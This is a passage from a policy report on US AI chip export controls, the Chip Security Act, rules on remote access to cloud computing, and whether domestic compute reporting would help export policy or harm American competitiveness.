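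That version would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go to or move within foreign countries. The mechanism must let officials check, as far as practicable, whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The department could choose from several methods, including location signals, on-site inspections and statements by the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company could lie in its statement, just as it could in a compute report. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, so a company might have time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

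Location signals work by timing how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known site. Only that chip can answer the message. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. Several servers can narrow the area further. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes the bill and called its mandates "potentially infeasible." Foster says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could implement them.

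The bill has better prospects than any proposal for compute reporting. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on December 3, the day of the hearing, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not passed the defense bill as of December 5.

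Another idea is to pay informants. Sens. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed in 2025 that BIS give whistleblowers a share of the fines that result from their information. A warehouse worker could report seeing colleagues peel Nvidia's labels off servers, which neither a quarterly total nor a customer list would show. Rewards also require nothing of companies that obey the law. But they depend on someone coming forward, and a small smuggling ring may have no one willing to.

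Hawks also want BIS to have more investigators. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that the agency lacks the resources to stop smuggling. More staff could do more checks like the one at Megaspeed, where BIS agents needed Singapore's police to cooperate. Any reporting system would also need staff to investigate the gaps it revealed. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes to reduce that work by certifying distributors, using only preapproved shipping companies and replacing paper waybills with digital ones. Under this proposal, the shipping companies would report to BIS, but owners who keep their chips in the United States would not have to.

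| Measure | American front company | Foreign data center | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large clusters | Very unlikely to reveal it | No information on foreign owners | A few large owners |
| Domestic chip register | Identifies the last registered owner of a missing chip | No information on chips first sold abroad | Every owner in the United States |
| Location signals | Show that a chip has moved, if it has the mechanism | Show whether a chip has left its approved site | Chip makers and exporters |
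| Whistleblower rewards | Reveal what an insider knows | Reveal what an insider knows | Informants and BIS |
| More enforcement staff | Can visit the buyer | Can visit with the host country's help | BIS |

Scott asked at the hearing whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight." The question was about smuggling, foreign intermediaries and remote access by Chinese developers, although it may sound like an opening for advocates of compute reporting. The measures Scott endorsed that day restrict exports and do not address what an American company does with chips it keeps at home.

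The Chip Security Act may still leave a gap that a domestic register could fill. Its requirement applies to chips that go abroad, but a front company buys its chips as a domestic customer. If Nvidia puts the location mechanism in every chip, a chip that a front company smuggles out of Texas will have it. But if Nvidia adds it only to chips for export, smugglers will have a reason to buy more chips inside the United States, where no one would be tracking them.

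## Reporting foreign customers who rent American computing power

A Chinese company that wants American chips can rent them over the internet instead of smuggling them. Officials call this remote access, and until November 2026 American law rarely prevented it.

The license requirement for AI chips depends on where the buyer is headquartered. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a license to buy them, as guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirms. But a Singaporean data center could buy the same chips without a license and rent them to the subsidiary, which would find them nearly as useful for training a model as chips it owned. When training ended, the subsidiary could download the model's weights and send them to Shenzhen.

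Moolenaar's House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centers. It also cites reports that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was using a provider called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. The project would cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani's hardware had been worth about $100 million before the deal. At 40 percent utilization, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that rented computing power could increase China's supply by at least 60 percent in 2026.

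Renting also gives Washington control that it loses when it allows a sale. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a cloud company can limit how much a customer uses or cut the customer off at any time. To use that control, someone has to know who the customer is. A know-your-customer rule requires the cloud company to find out and, in some versions, to tell the government.

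### The customer reports of 2023 and 2024

Trump started this policy. On January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, he signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying the identity of foreign cloud customers. The concern then was hackers who rented American servers to disguise where their attacks came from.

Section 4.2(c) of Biden's 2023 order extended the policy to AI. It told the department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would have had to identify the customer and disclose the training run. Until the department set its own criteria, the section applied only to runs that passed the order's interim thresholds for both training and clusters. Cloud companies would also have had to bar foreign resellers from offering their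 services unless the resellers supplied the same information.

For these reports, Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, not the Defense Production Act. The emergency powers law, passed in 1977, lets a president regulate transactions with foreigners during a declared emergency. Obernolte's complaint about stretching a law on wartime supplies therefore did not apply to this part of the order.

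The Commerce Department published its proposed rule on January 29, 2024. A cloud company would have had to collect and verify each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and network addresses, and identify the customer's real owners. This requirement would have applied to accounts of any size.

The second part would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who were training a covered model. Within 15 days of learning of the training, the company would have had to report the customer's details, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the customer's security practices. The department left the definition of a covered model to a later notice, so cloud companies could not tell how many reports they would have to file.

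The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. Trump then revoked Biden's order, which had called for the training reports, but left in place his own 2021 order, which supports the identity checks. The checks therefore lost less legal support than the reports did.

A much narrower duty took effect on January 15, 2026, when BIS began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists customer checks and remote-access safeguards among the conditions. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that an exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located, or have parent companies, in China or seven other countries. This requirement applies only to chips that BIS considers under that policy.

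### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export. It concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that might have needed a license to ship a server to Beijing could therefore generally let someone in Beijing log in to the same server in Virginia without one.

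The Remote Access Security Act would change that by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let BIS require licenses for remote access. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under American jurisdiction, over a network and from another location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) emphasizes that the bill only grants authority, so BIS would still have to decide which items, users and uses to control.

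The bill does not itself require cloud companies to report customers, but they would have to know who their customers are to comply with it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects that providers would have to verify that buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a license. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, also expects providers to need documents for each transaction.

The House passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0 that month, and the full House passed it 369–22 on January 12, 2026. Moolenaar said the bill would make clear that cloud computing is subject to export control law "just like physical chips." Republican Senators Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democratic Senators Ron Wyden and Chris Coons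 are backing a companion bill. In July 2026, American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* still listed the act as pending in Congress.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued an interim final rule without waiting for the Senate. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and the public can comment until January 19. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

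The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the chips that make a rental possible. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. If a data center starts serving such companies later, its owner or operator may need a license then. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions.

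"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is about 15,800. Its TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the speed doubles while the number of bits halves. Using TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity about precision in the 2024 reporting proposal.

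The limit is about 760 H100s, or about 330 Blackwell chips. The cluster threshold in the 2024 proposal was more than 130 times higher. At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s would need over ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers many customers who could never train a frontier model on their rented chips. BIS is also concerned about customers who run advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them. ByteDance's reported cluster in Malaysia would be about 108 times the limit.

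The rule requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. It does not bring back the 2024 proposal to require a report on each foreign training run. The explicit reporting duty is in the part of the rule that requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the license as long as they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster writes that whoever exports or transfers the chips must do the reporting.

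Data centers inside the United States appear to fall outside the rule. BIS writes "wherever located" in one passage and "overseas data centers" in another. But the license requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and export regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. Moving a chip from a factory in Texas to a data center in Virginia is none of these. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close that gap.

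| Instrument | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4.2(c) of the 2023 order | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | A foreign customer's large training run | Revoked |
| Proposed rule of January 2024 | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Any foreign account for identity checks, and a large training run for reports | Never took effect |
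| Remote Access Security Act | Whomever BIS chooses to regulate | Foreign remote access that BIS decides to control | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| BIS interim rule of November 2026 | Exporters and foreign data center operators | More than 12 million TPP for Chinese or other listed companies | In effect |

### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company can learn a lot about a customer without looking at the customer's work. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud companies keep records for the government, verify what customers do and enforce rules against violators. They argue that information most providers already have can show how much computing a customer used and whether the chips were training a large model or running one.

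| What the provider can see | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and stated owners | Whether the customer is foreign or restricted | A front company may hide the real owner |
| Payment | Who is paying, and through which bank | Someone else may pay the bill |
| Chip-hours, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the hours rented | The most operations the customer could have performed | Chips sit idle part of the time |
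| Network traffic and power use | Whether the chips are training a model or serving users | The customer can disguise the pattern |

The network pattern can help distinguish training a model from using one to answer users' questions. Chips training a model together exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, while chips answering questions exchange less data and have a workload that rises and falls with the time of day.

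The provider normally cannot see the content of the work. Customers encrypt their data, and the provider has no legitimate reason to read their code. It may know that a customer spent two months training a large model on 20,000 chips, but not whether the model will translate novels or find flaws in power-plant software. This makes it hard for a provider to apply a rule that depends on the purpose of the work. The November rule, for example, exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show. ByteDance has an obvious use for such a system, and if it claimed the exemption, the provider would have to trust the claim or ask for much more intrusive access.

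*Example: one training run, three providers*

Suppose the 2024 rule had taken effect with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and a Chinese developer wanted to train a model using 1.2×10^26. It could set up companies in Singapore, Dublin and Delaware, each renting 20,000 H100s in Virginia from a different American cloud company. The Singapore company would train for about 58 days at 40 percent utilization, perform 4×10^25 operations, and save the weights. The Dublin company would copy them to the second provider and continue for another 58 days. The Delaware company would finish the training at the third.

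A developer that works in sequence has little extra to do beyond moving a file twice, and it avoids the delays of running one job across distant sites at once.

Each provider bills its customer for about 28 million chip-hours. If the chips had never been idle, that would have been enough for about 10^26 operations, which is the threshold. A provider that measures utilization will calculate that the customer actually used 4×10^25 operations, below the threshold, and will not have to report. The Delaware company is American on paper, so the third provider would not have to report even a larger run.

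Someone with all three sets of records might notice that a large file left the first provider the day before a file of the same size reached the second, or that one bank account paid two of the bills. No single provider can make that comparison, and the government could do so only if providers also sent it records of large customers whose training was below the threshold.

A limit on rented capacity would make splitting the job much less useful. In a foreign data center, 20,000 H100s for a Chinese customer would be about 26 times the November rule's limit, no matter how short the rental. The rule also adds up capacity across data centers that work as a unified whole. The developer would do better to hide who owns the three companies than to divide the work, so the identity check is more valuable than the count of operations.

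### The cloud industry's objections

A provider that must report its foreign customers has to check every customer to find out which ones are foreign. This was a serious objection to the 2024 proposal, which covered even a student in Toronto renting one small server. Egan and Heim's proposal avoids most of the problem with a threshold high enough to capture mainly frontier development. A customer who wants 760 H100s probably has to negotiate a contract anyway, and the provider will want to know that the customer can pay.

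Cloud companies may also lose business, because a foreign company that dislikes handing over its ownership records can rent from a competitor elsewhere. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, warns in *Beyond Chips* that export controls can raise American companies' compliance costs and reduce their share of foreign markets. That share is large. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the investment value. These figures are rough because they rely on public announcements through the third quarter of 2024.

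The same figure shows how much a customer-reporting rule could cover abroad, since Washington can regulate American companies wherever they operate. Aolani would still escape a rule that applied only to American providers. The November rule partly addresses the competition objection because it applies to the chips, so a Malaysian company with Nvidia hardware faces the same limit as an American one. It does not cover providers that use Huawei's chips, but Huawei makes too few for those providers to take much of the business.

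The Remote Access Security Act creates a different worry, because it covers "negligent" as well as deliberate access and carries civil and criminal penalties. A cloud company that believed the Delaware company's paperwork could face investigation. Latham & Watkins also note that the bill is broad enough to let BIS regulate many technologies besides AI chips. They suggest that cloud companies consider screening customers by location and logging who uses their machines. BIS could reduce both risks by covering only large amounts of AI computing and protecting companies that carry out the required checks, but the text the House passed includes neither protection.

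American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* goes further and argues that the act would probably limit AI development in the United States. Whether it would depends on how BIS uses its new authority. Few American developers would be affected if BIS required licenses for Chinese companies that rent hundreds of chips, but it could affect many by requiring them for ordinary software that foreigners use online.

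### Whether a hawk must then accept domestic reporting

If a legislator agrees that cloud companies should report Chinese customers, advocates can argue that reporting American developers too is a small next step. The providers that rent hardware to OpenAI and Anthropic already have records of the chip-hours used in many of the most important American training runs. The government could collect those figures on the form it used for foreign customers, and the developers would have no paperwork. Egan and Heim designed their scheme both to improve oversight of frontier AI and to close gaps in export controls. They took the idea from banking, where American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 whatever the customer's nationality.

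If the reporting duty covers only foreign customers, a Chinese developer can avoid it by registering a company in the United States, for example in Delaware. Hawks worried about remote access therefore have their own reason to want records on American customers too. Those records should show who really owns every large customer, which providers would have to find out.

But that reason supports little beyond checking who the customer is. Once a provider has confirmed that a customer is OpenAI, knowing the size and dates of OpenAI's next training run would not help the government tell whether China is renting American chips. An advocate who wants those details reported still has to show what the government would do with them.

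A hawk can also defend the distinction on principle. Washington has long decided which foreigners may use sensitive American technology, and a Chinese company has no right to rent an American chip, but Americans do not ordinarily need the government's permission to use their own computers. A report on a Chinese customer may lead the government to cut the customer off, which is what the hawk wants. If a report on an American developer led to the same result, it would confirm the hawk's fear that reporting leads to licensing.

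The main bills preserve this distinction. The House-passed bill defines remote access as access by a foreign person, so BIS could not use that definition to make an American developer report its own training. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the AI OVERWATCH Act, Mast's bill on chip exports, would exempt qualifying American cloud companies from certain licenses when they deploy chips in most countries. The companies would have to keep control of the chips and meet security standards. A legislator can vote for either bill without giving a later administration a power it could use against American laboratories.

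The monthly reports in the November rule are a partial exception, since they show that the Trump administration does not exempt companies from reporting just because they are headquartered in the United States. It was willing to drop a license requirement for American companies in five countries in return for regular information. But the purpose was still to keep chips from China, and the reports cover chips that leave the United States. They are a better precedent for letting companies report instead of getting a license than for requiring reports on training inside the United States.

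A hawk can therefore accept customer reporting and reject developer reporting without contradiction. But the hawk would find it harder to argue that developer reporting is impractical or expensive, because the cloud companies would already have much of the information. The disagreement would then be mostly about whether the government needs that information.

As a compromise, cloud companies could verify all large customers and keep the records, but send the government only those of foreign customers. Investigators who suspected the Delaware company could get its records with a subpoena or court order. This arrangement would be fairly familiar, since the Stored Communications Act of 1986 already limits when providers may give customer records to the government without legal process. It would help expose front companies, but officials would get no advance notice of an American developer's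 training run, because they would have to suspect something before they could request records.

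## The argument that export policy needs domestic data

Export rules may limit how many chips American companies can sell to China and how powerful those chips can be, or require vendors to fill some customers' orders first. Advocates of compute reporting argue that officials can't set these limits and priorities well unless they know how many chips American companies have, how many more they want and what they use them for. The argument should appeal to China hawks because it presents domestic reporting as a way to make export restrictions more accurate.

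Export officials need data on domestic computing power to judge how many chips companies can sell abroad without leaving American buyers short, which chips matter for training frontier models, and how large the American lead over China is. The January 2026 rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip is the best test of the argument, because it ties the number of chips China may buy to the number American customers have bought.

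### How the H200 rule counts American sales

Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell the H200 and AMD the comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to a summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15, ending a presumption that BIS would deny licenses for these sales.

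To qualify, an exporter must tell BIS how many units of the chip it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. It must also show that the total processing performance of the chips going to China and Macau will be no more than 50 percent of the total shipped to those customers since the chip went on sale. Because the limit applies to each chip model separately, China may buy at most one chip for every two that American customers have bought.

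The exporter itself certifies these figures, and also that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. BIS promises to confirm the certifications routinely, by whatever methods it considers appropriate. An independent American laboratory must test every shipment, but it checks the speed and memory of a sample of chips, not the sales count. BIS estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours, assuming companies would file 100 more applications a year. Its estimate for its 2024 reporting proposal was 5,000 hours.

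### What a 10 percent error would do

CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates the cap from public information. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the H200's generation by the end of 2025. CNAS assumes that 2 million of them were H200s, adds AMD chips with the computing power of 97,000 H200s, and assumes that American customers bought 85 percent of the total. That makes about 1.8 million chips in the United States and a cap of about 890,000.

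If the true American count were 10 percent lower, the cap would fall by about 90,000 chips. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, so 90,000 H200s at 40 percent utilization could perform 10^26 operations in about 32 days.

This estimate could easily be off by 10 percent. CNAS's 85 percent figure comes from an estimate of where the world's AI computing power was in early 2025, and the mix of H200 buyers may have been different.

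| Assumption | American sales, in H200-equivalents | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS's estimate | 1.8 million | 890,000 |
| American sales 10 percent lower | 1.6 million | 800,000 |
| American share of 75 percent instead of 85 | 1.6 million | 790,000 |
| BIS allows every chip that the rule could cover | 4.6 million | 2.3 million |

The choice of which chips to allow therefore matters much more than the accuracy of the count. CNAS also points out that the administration could change the rule or approve sales above the cap at any time.

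The count could still matter when approvals are close to the cap. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). That is almost exactly CNAS's estimate of the cap. If all of those chips were H200s or their equivalents, and American sales were 10 percent lower than CNAS estimates, the approvals would exceed the cap by nearly 80,000 chips.

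### Vendors' records and owners' reports

BIS can check most of this count without reports from cluster owners, because Nvidia and AMD have the sales records and BIS can demand them as a condition of a license. Owners' reports would be no better for this than for finding smuggled chips, because they would omit smaller buyers and would not list H200s separately.

The one real weakness of vendors' records is that they may not show which chips are for use in the United States, the only chips the rule counts. Nvidia sells mostly through intermediaries, so it may not know where its chips end up.

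*Example: a count that is too high*

Nvidia reports that it has sold 1.7 million H200s for use in the United States, which allows it to sell half that number, 850,000, to China. But one American cloud company sent 100,000 of its chips straight to data centers in Malaysia, and a front company in Texas smuggled 5,000 to China. The true count is therefore 1,595,000, and the cap should be 797,500. Counting the smuggled chips as American sales raised China's legal allowance by 2,500.

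A report from the cloud company would reveal the 100,000 chips in Malaysia if it listed chip models and locations. BIS might also find them in its export records if the cloud company filed the right papers. Probably only something like a register of every chip would reveal the other 5,000. Auditing the two vendors' sales against export records would fix most of the error without imposing a new duty on cluster owners.

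### Priority for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. It passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Khawam. The H200 rule kept a weaker form of the idea by requiring certification that exports will not delay American orders.

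There is good evidence that American buyers are short of chips. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (May 2026) finds that chip production has replaced electricity as the tightest limit on new AI computing power. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for the company's most advanced production was about three times what it could supply. Renting an H100 cost more in early 2026 than it had several years earlier, although newer chips had come out. Executives at OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta all said they could use more computing power than they could get.

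An older chip made for China can also take the place of a newer one made for an American company, because both draw on the same limited supply of wafers, memory and packaging. In March 2026, with H200 sales to China stalled, Nvidia moved some of its capacity at TSMC to its next generation of chips, for which it had firm orders from OpenAI, Google and other American companies. CNAS doubts that any exporter could credibly certify that its sales to China don't reduce the supply of chips to American buyers.

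CNAS reached these conclusions from earnings calls, rental prices and press reports. A report on computing clusters would have added little, since it lists the chips a company has but not those it is waiting for. Vendors' order books show who is waiting, but buyers sometimes order more than they need. During the chip shortage that followed the pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders to make sure they got enough, and manufacturers ended up with too much capacity.

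A priority law would give American companies another reason to inflate their chip orders. Officials could catch some of the companies that do this by asking how busy their existing chips are, because a company with idle chips does not have a shortage. Only the companies that run the chips can answer that question, but the 2024 proposal did not include chip utilization among the topics BIS had to cover.

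The data argument is also more useful to someone who wants to sell China a limited number of chips than to the many hawks who want to sell it none, because a total ban doesn't require a count of American sales. A legislator who accepts CNAS's account of the shortage has a reason to oppose any sale to China, however many chips Americans already own. Khawam quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who argues that the only sensible policy is to prohibit all exports of AI chips to China.

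### Which chips matter for frontier training

BIS also had to decide how powerful an exported chip could be. It set the limits at a total processing performance of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which data moves to and from memory) of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls below both limits, while a Blackwell chip, at about 36,000, is well over the processing limit.

Suppose American developers trained all their frontier models on Blackwells and used H200s only to answer customers' questions. An official might then consider the H200 safer to export. If several developers were still training on H200s, the export limit would look too generous. A vendor usually doesn't know how its customers use their chips, so the government would have to get this information from owners or developers.

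BIS would not have to collect the data every quarter, though. Only a few companies train frontier models, and BIS could survey each of them once before setting the limit, using the kind of survey it already sends to other industries. Current data would be more valuable if BIS adjusted the limits often. Flynn (2026), testifying for a technology trade association, urged Congress to leave such limits to BIS rather than fix them in law for years. Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would keep its thresholds unchanged for at least two years.

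Knowing which chips Americans use for training would also answer only part of the question. Feith (2026) notes that Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, is useful for running models on a large scale because of its memory. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s. Weaker chips can also replace stronger ones if there are enough of them. CNAS thinks 890,000 H200s would be enough to train models at least as good as the best American ones.

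### How large the American lead is

Estimates of the American lead in chip production already exist. Feith cites the Institute for Progress, which expects American production in 2026 to equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei's to equal 62,000 to 160,000. The American figure is 43 to 111 times Huawei's. A 10 percent error in the American figure would change the lower ratio to about 39 or 47. It is hard to think of an export decision that would depend on that difference.

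Most of the uncertainty is about China. To estimate Chinese production for 2026, CNAS averaged one forecast of 300,000 Huawei chips with another of 700,000, and got the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. Reports from American companies would not narrow that range.

A rule that limited China to a share of American computing power, such as the 10 percent in Moolenaar's plan, would make the American total more important. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. CNAS cites an American share of about three-quarters for early 2025. If that share still held at the end of the year, America had about 15 million and China's limit would be about 1.5 million.

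By Epoch AI's figures, China had between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million with smuggled chips included, which is between one and almost two times Moolenaar's limit. A 10 percent error in the American total would move the limit by 150,000, while the smuggling estimate has a range of 1.3 million.

Outside estimates of individual companies' computing power are less reliable. In January 2026 CNAS compared the H200 cap with an Epoch AI estimate of OpenAI's computing power in October 2025 and found them nearly equal. Epoch AI has since put OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, almost twice the cap. Growth in the last months of the year probably explains only part of the gap. A report from the owner or customer would give a better figure for OpenAI, but export rules depend on national totals, which are easier to estimate.

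Hawks in Congress have mostly asked for information about China. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 47–0 for a bill to commission a report on China's AI capabilities, according to Roll Call (2026). Mast's bill would require a strategy that assesses China's chip production before any exports to countries of concern, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In April the CIA, the National Security Agency and two departments gave Mast's committee and the House Intelligence Committee a classified briefing on how export controls affect competition with China. In a statement from the House Intelligence Committee (2026) after the briefing, the two chairmen said the controls had strengthened America's advantage.

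### What decided the H200 sales

The argument also assumes that better data would change officials' decisions. The history of chip sales to China since 2025 gives little support for that.

The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Phenomenal World attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and reports that hawks suspected the administration hoped for concessions in trade talks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the strategy was to make Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Later that year, the administration shelved a rule that would have extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Feith says it did so after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

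The H200 decision followed a similar course. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the arrangement as brokered by Huang and Trump. Trump announced it more than five weeks before BIS required exporters to count their American sales, so he cannot have relied on those counts. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people familiar with the matter, that BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

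The cap also did not determine how many chips reached China. Kessler told Congress in July that the number was still very small (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries came in August, and Beijing limited them with its own import licenses (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping, after $2.4 billion of sales in its latest quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). If the chips cost around $30,000 each, that was about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved.

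No one has shown that a more accurate count of American chips would have changed any of these decisions. Officials may have considered facts they never made public, but the known pressures were Nvidia's lobbying, the fee and relations with Beijing. The government's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models didn't depend on compute data either.

### Whether facts on the record make a bad decision costlier

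Advocates can reply that data matters even when it doesn't guide the decision. If an official approves a sale while a government report shows American companies waiting for the same chips, opponents can quote the report, and the official will have to defend the sale.

The best evidence for this reply came on November 19, 2026, when Mast used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish BIS's licensing records for AI chip sales to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Anyone defending the policy now has to explain these approvals. But the records are labeled "Approved, not shipped," according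 to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they don't show how many chips arrived.

It is harder to show that the release changed anything. Nvidia had announced its halt two days earlier. Two weeks later Sen. Tim Scott agreed to let three export-control bills into the annual defense bill, but by then Huang had lost his job over the Megaspeed scandal, which may be why Scott agreed.

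The president must notify Congress before major arms sales, and Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would apply a similar procedure to AI chips. Khawam argues that this would force the administration to spend political capital on every controversial sale. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales under the existing law, and none has stopped a sale. Informal consultation before formal notification has had more effect, because the State Department generally doesn't proceed while a senior member of a responsible committee has a hold on the sale. Information seems to matter most when legislators can use it to delay a decision.

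Mast also didn't need new reports from American companies, because BIS already had the figures from license applications, though the public had not seen them. Congress could require BIS to publish its approvals each quarter, along with the American sales count that each exporter certified. Chipmakers would object to the disclosure, but companies that own or rent computing clusters would have nothing to file.

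## Whether reporting costs American companies their lead

Every security argument for reporting assumes that the cost to American companies is smaller than the gain to the country. Opponents of Biden's order disagreed. Loesel (2026) writes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that Trump saw the duty to share safety test results as a threat to innovation and to America's lead over China. When BIS proposed its rule in 2024, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) warned that it would "deter innovation by adding unnecessary red tape." SIIA, a software trade association, was milder, asking in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) for a balance so that American innovation "does not fall behind in a globally competitive environment."

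Some of the strongest warnings about China concern laws much broader than a reporting requirement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that a 2026 bill by Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would end up "handing China the lead," according to Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*. Blackburn's bill includes open-ended liability and, according to the Free State Foundation (2026), licensing requirements. Thierer also told a House subcommittee, speaking of European rules and state laws, that regulation would "undercut our nation's efforts to stay ahead of China." Even if he is right about all of these, a quarterly report could still be harmless.

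Opponents who say that reporting would make America less competitive may mean that it would take staff time, delay models, expose trade secrets, burden smaller developers or lead to licensing. The evidence differs for each of these claims.

### Staff time and paperwork

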